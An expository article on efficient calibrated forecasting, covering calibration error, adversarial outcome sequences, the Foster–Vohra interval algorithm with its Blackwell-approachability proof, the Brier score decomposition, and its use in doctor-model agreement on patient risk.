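# Efficient calibrated forecasting and human-AI agreement on forecasts

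## What calibration is and how forecasts are made in sequence

Calibrated forecasting, a topic in statistics and computer science, concerns probability forecasts that match how often events happen. On days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. In one recent application, a doctor and a machine-learning model assess the same patients using different evidence and must agree on one risk estimate for each patient.

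The model has trained on far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode as input for a model. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) gives the example of how a patient reacts to touch. So even a model that is more accurate on average will sometimes be wrong where the doctor is right. Pooling all the evidence would be ideal but is rarely practical, since the model's input may be a list of thousands of numbers and the doctor's may be an impression that is hard to put into words. Forecasts are much easier to exchange. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a conference tutorial by Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), describes an imagined exchange about a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first two forecasts are 10% and 95%, the next two are 35%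 and 68%, and the parties settle on 65%.

Conversation doesn't always go this well. Two stubborn parties could keep repeating 10% and 95%, or two timid ones could settle on a figure worse than either's first. In the classical theory of agreement, both parties are ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities and draw every inference correctly. No doctor can reason this way, and for realistic patient data a computer usually can't either. Collina and colleagues looked for a condition that a program can meet with a reasonable amount of computation and that a person might plausibly meet too. They proved that a form of calibration is enough for quick agreement.

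### Forecasts in sequence

Calibration is a property of a long record of forecasts, so the basic setting has $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the forecaster announces a probability $p_t$ between 0 and 1 that some event will happen. The forecaster then sees the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, before the next round begins. Each round is a patient in the hospital example, but most of the literature uses days as rounds and rain as the event.

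The forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and can therefore correct for earlier errors. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid contrasts a forecaster who writes down all of the coming year's forecasts on 31 December with one who forecasts each day's outcome the day before, using everything known so far. The forecaster may also choose a forecast at random, for example by announcing 70% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds.

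### Why a single forecast cannot be checked

Suppose the agreed probability that a patient will develop sepsis is 65%. Whether she develops it or stays well, the outcome does not show whether the figure was right. Foster and Hart (2022) observe in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that, likewise, tomorrow's weather cannot prove a rain forecast wrong if the forecast is strictly between 0 and 1. We also cannot compare the 65% with the patient's true probability of sepsis. We cannot learn that probability from data, because no other patient has exactly her medical history and sequence of readings, and she lives through the day only once.

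A hospital can measure the share of patients who developed sepsis in a group that a patient belongs to, but she belongs to many groups, and their shares differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way. The insurer can instead look at customers who match her on age, weight, medical condition or some combination of these, but each choice gives a different death rate.

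They also discuss an older puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people in the stands, 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only person there who is both. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if one counts him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. (Read strictly, the counts give Alfred away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven where only ten people paid, so the one person in both groups must have paid. One more paying spectator restores the puzzle.)

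Averages over large groups don't have this problem, because anyone can count the outcomes. If a model's forecasts for a thousand patients average 20% and half of those patients fall ill, the model is wrong about the group, whatever is true of any one patient. Roth and Tolbert treat such a mismatch as a way to falsify a model from data, even a model presented as giving individual probabilities.

### Calibration and calibration error

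Calibration applies this test to days grouped by their forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if it rained on 30% of the days given a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other value the forecaster used. Dawid saw it as an advantage that this definition does not involve a true probability of rain. An earlier proposal had defined that probability as the frequency of rain on days alike in all relevant respects. Dawid doubted that anyone could identify such days, or that two forecasters would pick the same ones, whereas sorting days by forecast requires no judgement.

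A calibrated forecast is useful even to somebody who does not know the forecaster. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who hears the rain forecast in an unfamiliar city and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. If forecasts are calibrated everywhere, the traveller can follow the same rule in every city, such as carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%. A more cautious traveller can use 20%. Without calibration, the traveller would first have to learn how often it rains when the local forecaster says 70%. Foster and Hart also describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were not calibrated, so its purchasing team had learned to buy more than the forecast amount. When the retailer switched to a neural network that was calibrated and much more accurate, it lost money until the team stopped buying extra.

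Real records are never perfectly calibrated, and the *calibration error* measures how far they fall short. Here are ten days of forecasts and outcomes, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day.

| Day $t$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast $p_t$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Outcome $y_t$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

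The calculation starts by grouping the days by forecast. For example, a forecast of 0.2 on each of five days predicts one rainy day among them, and a forecast of 0.7 on each of four days predicts 2.8.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days predicted | Rainy days observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 | 3 | −0.2 |

Dropping the minus signs and adding gives a calibration error of 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Divided by the ten days, the average calibration error is 0.07. In symbols, the calibration error is

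$$\sum_{p}\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(p_t-y_t)\Big|,$$

where the outer sum runs over the distinct values that the forecaster used. Machine-learning papers often call the average version the expected calibration error, or ECE.

The absolute value applies to each group's sum, so daily misses can cancel within a group but not between groups. In the 0.7 group they partly cancel, since three rainy days contribute −0.3 each and the dry day +0.7, which leaves −0.2. But a forecaster cannot make up for too little rain predicted at 0.7 with too much predicted at 0.2. The single day at 0.5 accounts for most of the total. A value that appears only once always adds the full distance between forecast and outcome, because there are no other days to offset it. Many calibration algorithms therefore use only a short list of values, such as the multiples of 10%, so that each one recurs often.

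### Outcomes chosen by an opponent

Research on sequential calibration mostly does not assume that outcomes come from a fixed probability distribution, as a statistics course usually would. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats the problem as a game against Nature, which picks the whole sequence of outcomes at the start while the forecaster picks an algorithm. The outcomes may follow any pattern or none, but the forecasts cannot influence them. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of opponent oblivious.

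An *adaptive adversary* is stronger. It picks each outcome knowing all past forecasts and outcomes. In the usual definition, which *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) also states, only the forecaster's current random draw is hidden from it. The draw has to be hidden because an adversary that knew today's forecast could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. The average calibration error would then be at least one half whatever the forecaster did.

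Assuming an adversary gives a worst-case guarantee. Whatever a forecaster can achieve against an opponent trying to ruin its calibration, it can also achieve against any less hostile source of outcomes, such as the weather. Forecasters want such guarantees because the world changes. A poorly calibrated forecast is easy to correct on past data, by finding how often it rained when the forecast was 70% and announcing that frequency instead. But Foster and Hart point out that the right correction may differ from one period to the next, so their traveller may find the old rule useless when returning to the same city a year later.

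In a hospital, outcomes can respond to the forecasts. When the forecast probability of sepsis is high, doctors give antibiotics, which may prevent it. In a conversation, whether the parties are still discussing a patient after three exchanges depends on what each has said so far, so a distribution estimated beforehand would be a poor guide to those patients. A guarantee that holds for every sequence of outcomes covers them, and simple randomised algorithms provide one when the outcomes are yes-or-no.

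### What a forecast costs

A hospital can use such a guarantee only if a computer can produce each forecast before the next patient arrives and the promised accuracy is reached after a realistic number of patients. Efficiency is therefore measured by the computing time per round, the number of rounds needed, and how fast both grow as the number of possible outcomes rises above two.

The number of rounds needed is the smallest $T$ after which the average calibration error is guaranteed to be at most a target $\varepsilon$. The goal in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026) is to minimise this number. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hart (2022) proved in *Calibrated Forecasts* that $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds are enough when the error is averaged over the forecaster's random draws. By this bound, 1,000 rounds are enough for an error of 0.1, and a million are enough for an error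 of 0.01. At one rain forecast a day, a million rounds would take more than 2,700 years.

Computing time is a separate matter, so *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) asks how many rounds calibration needs "without computational considerations". Hart's proof shows why the distinction matters, because it establishes that a good strategy exists without constructing one. A strategy here is a complete plan with an instruction for every possible past, and by the thousandth day there are $2^{999}$ possible weather records, far too many for any computer to list.

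Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) gives a forecaster whose total computing time over $T$ rounds is at most a constant times $T^{7/2}\log T$. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies that bound by about twelve, whereas a running time of $2^T$ would double with every extra round.

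The third quantity is growth with $d$, the number of possible outcomes. When forecasting rain or no rain, $d=2$. For a model that forecasts which of ten diagnoses a patient will receive, $d=10$, and each forecast is a list of ten probabilities that add up to 1. If each probability must be a multiple of 10%, the number of possible forecasts rises from 11 when $d=2$ to 66 when $d=3$ and 92,378 when $d=10$. Calibration requires each forecast to match how often the outcomes occur when the forecaster uses it. In 2011 researchers knew of efficient algorithms only for two outcomes, and *Does an Efficient Calibrated Forecasting Strategy Exist?* (2011) posed the general case as an open question.

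These bounds ignore constant factors. An algorithm has calibration error $O(T^{2/3})$ if, for some constant $C$, its error never exceeds $C\cdot T^{2/3}$, whatever outcomes the opponent chooses. Foster and Vohra's algorithm has this bound. Dividing by $T$ gives an average error of order $T^{-1/3}$, which is equivalent to Hart's $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds for an average error of $\varepsilon$. The symbol $\Omega$ denotes a lower bound. Dagan and colleagues prove a bound of $\Omega(T^{0.54389})$, which means that for every forecaster, some outcome sequences force an error of at least a constant times $T^{0.54389}$.

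With a million rounds and the constants set to 1, the upper bound is 10,000 and the lower bound is about 1,800, so the best achievable error lies between them. Later work has lowered the upper bound slightly without closing the gap. When the two bounds have the same form, the rate is known up to a constant and is written with $\Theta$. This is now the case for the smooth calibration error, a more forgiving measure that treats nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same. Forecasters could already keep this error to $O(\sqrt{T})$, and in November 2026 *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proved that no forecaster can do better than $\Omega(\sqrt{T})$, so the rate is $\Theta(\sqrt{T})$.

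## A simple algorithm that is calibrated on every yes-or-no sequence

### Why the forecaster must randomise

An adversary who knows the day's forecast can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster uses no randomness, keeping the forecast secret does not help, because an adversary who knows the forecaster's rule can compute $p_t$ from past forecasts and outcomes before choosing $y_t$. Every forecast then misses by at least one half, and the misses cannot cancel, because all days with the same forecast have the same weather. If the forecaster says 40% on thirty days, it rains on all thirty, and those days add 30 × 0.6 = 18 to the calibration error. Over $T$ rounds the error is at least $T/2$. Gupta and Ramdas credit the argument to separate 1985 papers by Oakes and Dawid.

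The adversary can run the forecaster's program in advance and write down the whole sequence before the first day. It therefore also wins Foster and Vohra's version of the game, in which Nature fixes all the outcomes at the start. The resulting sequence can be very simple. If the forecaster says 50% on the first day and afterwards announces the share of rainy days so far, the adversary's weather alternates forever between dry and wet, starting with a dry day. Another forecaster could predict this sequence perfectly, but would fail on a different one.

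If the forecaster randomises, the adversary cannot predict which forecast will be drawn, so it needs a single outcome that makes several possible forecasts look bad at once. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that the more forecasts nature tries to make look bad, the more room forecasters have to look good.

### A proof without a program

Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. They wrote up the result in 1991 but did not publish it until 1998. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". Hart found a short proof in 1995, at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem.

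The proof begins by reversing the order of play, so that the adversary must reveal its strategy first. The strategy may involve randomness, but after any past it determines the probability of rain for the next day. The forecaster can compute that probability, round it to the nearest of $N$ evenly spaced values and announce the result.

Rounding then adds an error of at most $1/(2N)$ per day. Chance adds a second error, since it will rarely rain on exactly 70% of the days with a 70% chance of rain. Over $n$ days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expected value by at most about $\frac12\sqrt n$. The total over all forecasts is largest when each of the $N$ forecasts is used on $T/N$ days, which gives $N\cdot\frac12\sqrt{T/N}=\frac12\sqrt{NT}$. Per day this is $\frac12\sqrt{N/T}$, which falls to $1/(2N)$ once $T$ reaches $N^3$. The two errors then add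 up to at most $1/N$, and setting $N=1/\varepsilon$ gives Hart's figure of $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds for an average error of $\varepsilon$.

A real adversary reveals nothing in advance, so Hart uses the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers games with finitely many strategies in which one player wants to make a number small, the other wants to make it large, and both may randomise. If, for every strategy of the opponent, the first player has some reply that keeps the number below a given value, then the first player also has a single strategy that keeps it below that value whatever the opponent does. Hart warns that this kind of inference is usually a fallacy. For example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The inference is valid here because the game is finite and the players can randomise.

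The theorem does not specify what the forecaster should announce tomorrow. The forecaster could find out by listing every complete plan and solving for the best random mixture of them. Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper counts these plans. With the eleven multiples of 10% as forecasts, there are $11^{2^T-1}$ plans for $T$ days, a number that already has 1,066 digits for ten days. Randomising afresh after each possible weather record expresses the same mixture more compactly, but the number of possible records still doubles every day.

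### The interval algorithm

Foster and Vohra had an explicit algorithm in 1991, but their proof was very long. Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) gives an almost identical algorithm and proves in a few pages that it works.

The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal intervals and forecasts only their midpoints. With $m=10$, the possible forecasts are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For each interval $i$, it stores the number of days $n_i$ on which it forecast that midpoint and the number $r_i$ of those days that were rainy. The interval is in order if $r_i$ lies between $n_i(i-1)/m$ and $n_i\,i/m$. For example, the forecast 45% stands for the interval from 40% to 50%, so twenty days at 45% should include between 8 and 10 rainy days. If 13 were rainy, the interval has an excess of 3. If only 6 were rainy, it has a deficit of 2. An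 interval that the forecaster has never used is in order.

Each day the forecaster applies the following rule.

1. If some interval is in order, announce its midpoint.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring intervals of which the lower has an excess $E$ and the upper has a deficit $D$. Announce the lower midpoint with probability $D/(E+D)$ and the upper midpoint with probability $E/(E+D)$.

Step 2 always finds a pair. The lowest interval cannot have a deficit, because its permitted number of rainy days starts at zero, and the highest cannot have an excess. So if no interval is in order, the lowest has an excess and the highest has a deficit. The first interval with a deficit, counting up from the lowest, is then just above one with an excess.

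The probabilities here follow Carvajal's *Statistical Calibration* (2009), which corrects a mistake in Foster's printed formula. The published version of Carvajal's paper has a misprint in the same place, corrected in a later copy. The interval with the larger error gets the smaller probability. The proof below shows why this is the right choice, though it may look backwards.

The algorithm can be run by hand with $m=2$, where the only forecasts are 0.25 and 0.75. In this example, the forecaster chooses the lower interval when both are in order.

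| Round | What the rule prescribes | Forecast drawn | Outcome | Excess at 0.25 | Deficit at 0.75 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | either, with probability 1/2 each | 0.25 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 with probability 1/3, 0.75 with probability 2/3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

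In round 1, the forecast is 0.25 and it rains. After one day, the interval from 0 to 0.5 allows at most 0.5 rainy days, so it now has an excess of 0.5. By round 3, each interval's fraction of rainy days lies outside that interval, so the forecaster has to choose its forecast at random.

In round 4, the randomisation ensures that the adversary gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. The excess is 1 and the deficit is 0.5, so the sum of their squares is 1.25. If the adversary chooses rain, there is a 1/3 probability that the forecaster draws 0.25, which raises the excess to 1.5 and the sum by 1.25. With probability 2/3 the forecaster draws 0.75, which removes the deficit and lowers the sum by 0.25. The expected change is +0.25. If the adversary chooses a dry day, the sum falls by 0.75 with probability 1/3 and rises by 0.75 with probability 2/3, so the expected change is again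 +0.25.

### Why the error stays small

Let $S$ be the sum of all squared excesses and deficits. The main step of the proof shows that the expected value of $S$ grows by at most 1 per round, whatever the adversary does.

If an interval has no calibration error when the forecaster uses it, one day can raise its error to at most 1, so $S$ grows by at most 1.

When the forecaster randomises, the two intervals share an endpoint $q$. For the pair 45% and 55%, $q$ is 0.5. The lower interval's excess is its number of rainy days minus $q$ times its number of days, so a day with outcome $y$ changes the excess by $y-q$ if the forecaster draws the lower midpoint. If the forecaster draws the upper midpoint, the deficit there changes by $q-y$, exactly the opposite amount. (A single day can also carry an interval from excess to deficit or back, but the new error is then smaller than this calculation gives.)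 Since $(E+y-q)^2=E^2+2E(y-q)+(y-q)^2$, and likewise for $D$, the expected change in $S$ is at most

$$\frac{D}{E+D}\cdot 2E(y-q)+\frac{E}{E+D}\cdot 2D(q-y)+(y-q)^2=(y-q)^2\le 1.$$

The first two terms cancel whether $y=0$ or $y=1$. A larger excess has a larger effect on the sum of squares, but the smaller probability of drawing it exactly offsets this.

After $T$ rounds the expected value of $S$ is therefore at most $T$. The calibration error depends on the errors themselves, however, and not on their squares. If the squares of $m$ numbers add up to $S$, the numbers add up to at most $\sqrt{mS}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So the excesses and deficits together come to at most $\sqrt{mT}$ on average over the random draws. One more term is needed because calibration error compares rainy days with the forecast itself, which is the midpoint of the interval. The midpoint is $1/(2m)$ from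 either end, which adds at most $T/(2m)$ over $T$ days. Altogether,

$$\text{expected calibration error}\;\le\;\sqrt{mT}+\frac{T}{2m}.$$

Using more intervals shrinks the rounding term but leaves fewer rounds in each interval for errors to average out. The bound is smallest at $m=T^{1/3}$ intervals, where it equals $\frac32T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, that is 100 intervals.

| Intervals $m$ | $\sqrt{mT}$ | $T/(2m)$ | Bound on the error | Bound on the average error |
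|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 50,000 | 53,162 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 500 | 32,123 | 0.032 |

Over a million rounds, an adversary can force an error of at least 500,000 on any forecaster who does not randomise. Hart's existence proof gives a bound of at most 10,000 for the same number of rounds, and the explicit algorithm's bound is only 1.5 times as large.

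The forecaster needs to know $T$ to choose $m$. When $T$ is unknown, *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) uses a standard remedy. The forecaster works in successive periods and starts afresh in each one, with a grid suited to that period's length.

### Blackwell approachability

Foster's proof uses an existing technique. The algorithm is a special case of a strategy that the mathematician David Blackwell described in 1956 for games in which each round gives the player a list of numbers instead of a single number. The player wants the average of these lists to end up in a target set, whatever the opponent does. The set must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

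*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) uses a small example to show why such games need repetition. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and the first player wants the numbers to be equal. The first player can copy the opponent's number if they see it before choosing, but no number chosen blind works against every opponent. Knowing the opponent's move is therefore an advantage, unlike in the games that the minimax theorem covers. But if they play many rounds, the first player can repeat the opponent's previous number each time, and after $T$ rounds the two players' averages differ by at most $1/T$.

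Blackwell proved that a player can bring the average as close as desired to a closed convex target if and only if the player could hit the target in expectation in a single round against any opponent who announced a randomised strategy beforehand. In forecasting, the list has two entries for each interval, its excess and its deficit. A negative excess means that the frequency of rain is below the interval's upper end, and a negative deficit means that it is above the lower end. The target consists of all lists without a positive entry. Suppose the adversary announces a 43% chance of rain. The forecaster says 45%, which lies in the interval from 40% to 50%. The expected excess for that day is 0.43 − 0.50 = −0.07, and the expected deficit is 0.40 − 0.43 = −0.03. The forecaster can respond in the same way to any announced chance of rain, and can therefore approach the target.

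Hart's proof starts from the same observation, that forecasting is easy when the probability is known. Blackwell's theorem also supplies a rule for each round. The player finds the point of the target nearest to the current average and randomises so that, whatever the opponent does, the next payoff is not expected to push the average further from the target. For the interval forecaster, this rule gives the probabilities $D/(E+D)$ and $E/(E+D)$. Mannor and Stoltz use the theorem to prove in ten lines that calibrated forecasters exist for any finite number of outcomes, though their forecaster must solve an optimisation problem in every round.

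Foster and Hart later found a version for yes-or-no outcomes that doesn't use intervals. The possible forecasts are the multiples of $1/N$, and for each one the program records only the number of rainy days minus the number predicted. If this difference is zero for some forecast, the forecaster announces that forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster randomises between two neighbouring forecasts whose differences have opposite signs. These two forecasts have no endpoint in common, so their expected drifts do not quite cancel, and the average error settles at the order of $1/\sqrt N$. Foster and Hart reduce the long-run average error to at most $1/(2N)$ by comparing frequencies of rain instead of numbers of rainy days. No forecaster restricted to these values can guarantee a smaller error, because if it rains with probability $1/(2N)$ each day, the nearest available forecasts, 0 and $1/N$, are both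 off by that amount.

### Randomness, time and memory

The algorithm needs very little randomness, because it always draws between two neighbouring forecasts. With 100 intervals they might be 44.5% and 45.5%. In Foster's words, the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast". But the adversary must choose the weather before learning which forecast was drawn. Otherwise the adversary could make it rain after every lower forecast and keep it dry after every upper one, and the excess and the deficit would both keep growing.

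Mannor and Stoltz explain why the forecaster cannot skip the draw and announce the average of the two forecasts. The forecaster would again be using a rule without randomness, which the adversary can defeat. The average would also be a new value with its own record, so announcing it would not correct the errors at its two neighbours.

Gupta and Ramdas found that the forecaster doesn't need randomness if it announces both neighbouring forecasts and the calibration test counts only the one nearer to the outcome. A dry day then reduces the lower forecast's excess, and a rainy day reduces the upper forecast's deficit. No interval is ever out by more than 1, so the term $\sqrt{mT}$ in the bound becomes $m$. For a million rounds and 100 intervals, the bound falls from 15,000 to 5,100. Gupta and Ramdas also proved that no such improvement is possible under the usual rules, because for a fixed number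 of intervals an adversary can keep the average error above the rounding allowance by an amount that shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt T$. Forecasters who announce a single value without randomising can still succeed under more forgiving measures of calibration.

The program stores two whole numbers for each interval, or 200 numbers in the example with a million rounds. The simplest way to apply the rule is to check the intervals one by one, which takes at most $m$ steps per round. With $m=T^{1/3}$, the total is at most $T^{4/3}$ steps, or 100 million for a million forecasts.

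A binary search is faster. The program checks the middle interval first and uses it if it is in order. Otherwise it continues in the upper half if the interval has an excess, or in the lower half if it has a deficit, until it finds an interval that is in order or a suitable pair of neighbours. For 100 intervals this takes at most seven checks. In general the number of checks grows like $\log m$, or like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for an average error of $\varepsilon$. Abernethy and colleagues were the first to present a calibration algorithm with logarithmic running time in $1/\varepsilon$, which they obtained by turning Blackwell's problem into an online optimisation problem. They report that all earlier algorithms needed time that grew as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

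The only information about the weather that the program stores is how often it rained after each forecast. It has no barometer readings and no model of the atmosphere, and it would treat election results or sepsis cases in the same way. Foster and Hart think "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting, because each announcement serves to repair the record of earlier ones. They add that it should therefore not be surprising when public forecasts of yes-or-no events are well calibrated. When the website FiveThirtyEight reviewed its record in 2019, it had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events, of which 9% had happened. Foster and Hart suggest only that calibration is easy to achieve, not that such forecasters consciously balance their errors in this way.

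## What calibration does not tell you about a forecast

The interval algorithm is calibrated without any knowledge of the weather, so a good calibration record cannot show that a forecaster has such knowledge. Foster and Vohra compare three forecasters on a sequence of alternating dry and rainy days.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
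| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Forecaster A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Forecaster B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A and B are calibrated, but C is not, because it never rains after C forecasts 10% and always rains after C forecasts 90%. Yet C is more useful than A to someone planning a picnic. C also has a much better (lower) *Brier score*, which is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome.

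### Calibration and refinement

The Brier score is the sum of two parts, and calibration is only one of them. Let $n_p$ be the number of rounds with forecast $p$, and let $\bar y_p$ be the fraction of those rounds in which the event happened. In each of them, $p-y_t=(p-\bar y_p)+(\bar y_p-y_t)$. Squaring this and adding over the $n_p$ rounds gives

$$\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(p-y_t)^2=n_p(p-\bar y_p)^2+\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(\bar y_p-y_t)^2+2(p-\bar y_p)\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}(\bar y_p-y_t).$$

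The last sum is zero because $\bar y_p$ is the average of the outcomes in it. The middle term equals $n_p\,\bar y_p(1-\bar y_p)$ because every outcome is 0 or 1. Adding over all forecast values and dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(p_t-y_t)^2=\underbrace{\sum_p\frac{n_p}{T}(p-\bar y_p)^2}_{\text{calibration score}}+\underbrace{\sum_p\frac{n_p}{T}\,\bar y_p(1-\bar y_p)}_{\text{refinement score}}.$$

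The calibration score is computed like the average calibration error, but with squares instead of absolute values. A's Brier score of 0.25 comes entirely from the refinement score, and C's 0.01 comes entirely from the calibration score. The ten days of forecasts in the first section have a calibration score of 0.026 and a refinement score of 0.155, which add up to a Brier score of 0.181.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe a forecaster as sorting days into bins, one for each forecast value, and then labeling each bin with a number. The refinement score depends only on the sorting, and it is low when the days in each bin have similar outcomes. C sorts the days perfectly but mislabels both bins, while A puts every day into a single bin and labels it correctly.

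Anyone with the record can correct the labels afterwards by changing C's 10% to 0% and its 90% to 100%. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" achieves nearly the same gain during the forecasting. Sorting the days better requires knowledge of the weather. Suppose rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days, so that the chance of rain is 90% on a day that follows a dry day and then a rainy one. A forecaster who notices this can put such days in their own bin, where the variance is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin, no sorting helps, and the refinement score stays near 0.25 in the long run.

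Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score tests expertise better than calibration alone. It works best for comparing forecasters on the same events, because a judge who sees only one forecaster's score may not know how predictable the events were. A score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect on a fair coin, but it is very poor for weather that alternates in a regular pattern.

### What a calibrated forecast guarantees

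Calibration does give a guarantee to people who have only the forecast to act on. Let $u(a,y)$, a number between 0 and 1, be someone's payoff from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. If the event has probability $p$, the expected payoff is $u(a,p)=p\,u(a,1)+(1-p)\,u(a,0)$. A person who trusts the forecast takes the action $a_p$ that maximizes $u(a,p)$. Collina and colleagues prove that if the average calibration error is at most $\varepsilon$, no other rule for turning forecasts into actions raises the average payoff per round by more than $2\varepsilon$ over trusting the forecast.

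To prove this, take any other rule, and let $b_p$ be the action it prescribes after forecast $p$. On the days with forecast $p$, an action $a$ earns $u(a,\bar y_p)$ on average. This differs from $u(a,p)$ by at most $|p-\bar y_p|$, since payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$u(a_p,\bar y_p)\;\ge\;u(a_p,p)-|p-\bar y_p|\;\ge\;u(b_p,p)-|p-\bar y_p|\;\ge\;u(b_p,\bar y_p)-2|p-\bar y_p|.$$

The middle step holds because $a_p$ is the best action if $p$ is the true probability. The average of $2|p-\bar y_p|$ over all days is twice the average calibration error.

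Suppose the traveller values a dry walk without an umbrella at 1, a wet one at 0, and any walk with an umbrella at 0.3. Carrying the umbrella is then worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 70%. Forecaster A always forecasts 50%, so the traveller leaves the umbrella at home and averages 0.5 a day. The guarantee holds here because the only alternative for someone who knows only A's forecast is to carry the umbrella every day, which gives 0.3.

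A traveller who has noticed that the weather alternates can take the umbrella on even days only. This earns 0.65 a day, which is 0.15 more than trusting A, even though A is perfectly calibrated. The proof does not apply to this traveller because it treats all days with the same forecast as one group, in which every action faces the same frequency of rain. A person with other information can split the group. Following forecaster C, who is uncalibrated, would also have earned the traveller 0.65 a day.

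C's miscalibration can still hurt somebody. A traveller who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 95% will get wet on days when rain is certain but C says 90%. Any uncalibrated forecaster can cause this kind of harm. If it rains on 60% of the days with a 40% forecast, people whose threshold is between 40% and 60% lose by trusting it. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) credits Foster and Vohra with a similar result for *swap regret*, which is how much a decision maker would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts the forecasts has any swap regret.

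*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) considers people, such as doctors, who see a model's confidence and also have some confidence in their own judgement. For a broad class of payoffs, in some situations a rational person can never reach the best decisions using calibrated confidence values. Calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's own confidence, a case of multicalibration, is enough to remove this obstacle.

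### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

An employer who wants to hire a weather expert could use a stricter test than calibration overall, such as checking calibration on odd and even days separately. This would expose forecaster A, since it never rains on the odd days. But if the weather alternates between two dry days and two rainy days, a constant forecast of 50% passes this test, even though rain always follows two dry days. The employer could add a check for that pattern, and then for others. Foster and Vohra report that even using every check a computer program could carry out would not be enough, because some randomised forecaster passes them all in the long run on every sequence of weather.

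*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that this problem affects a much wider class of tests than calibration. Suppose a test uses only forecasts and outcomes, reaches a verdict after a finite number of rounds, and, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can also pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, on every sequence of outcomes.

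The proof reverses the order of play, as Hart's does. A forecaster who knew Nature's random strategy could announce the true probabilities, which the test must pass. By a version of the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a random strategy that does as well against every sequence. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test with the same two properties.

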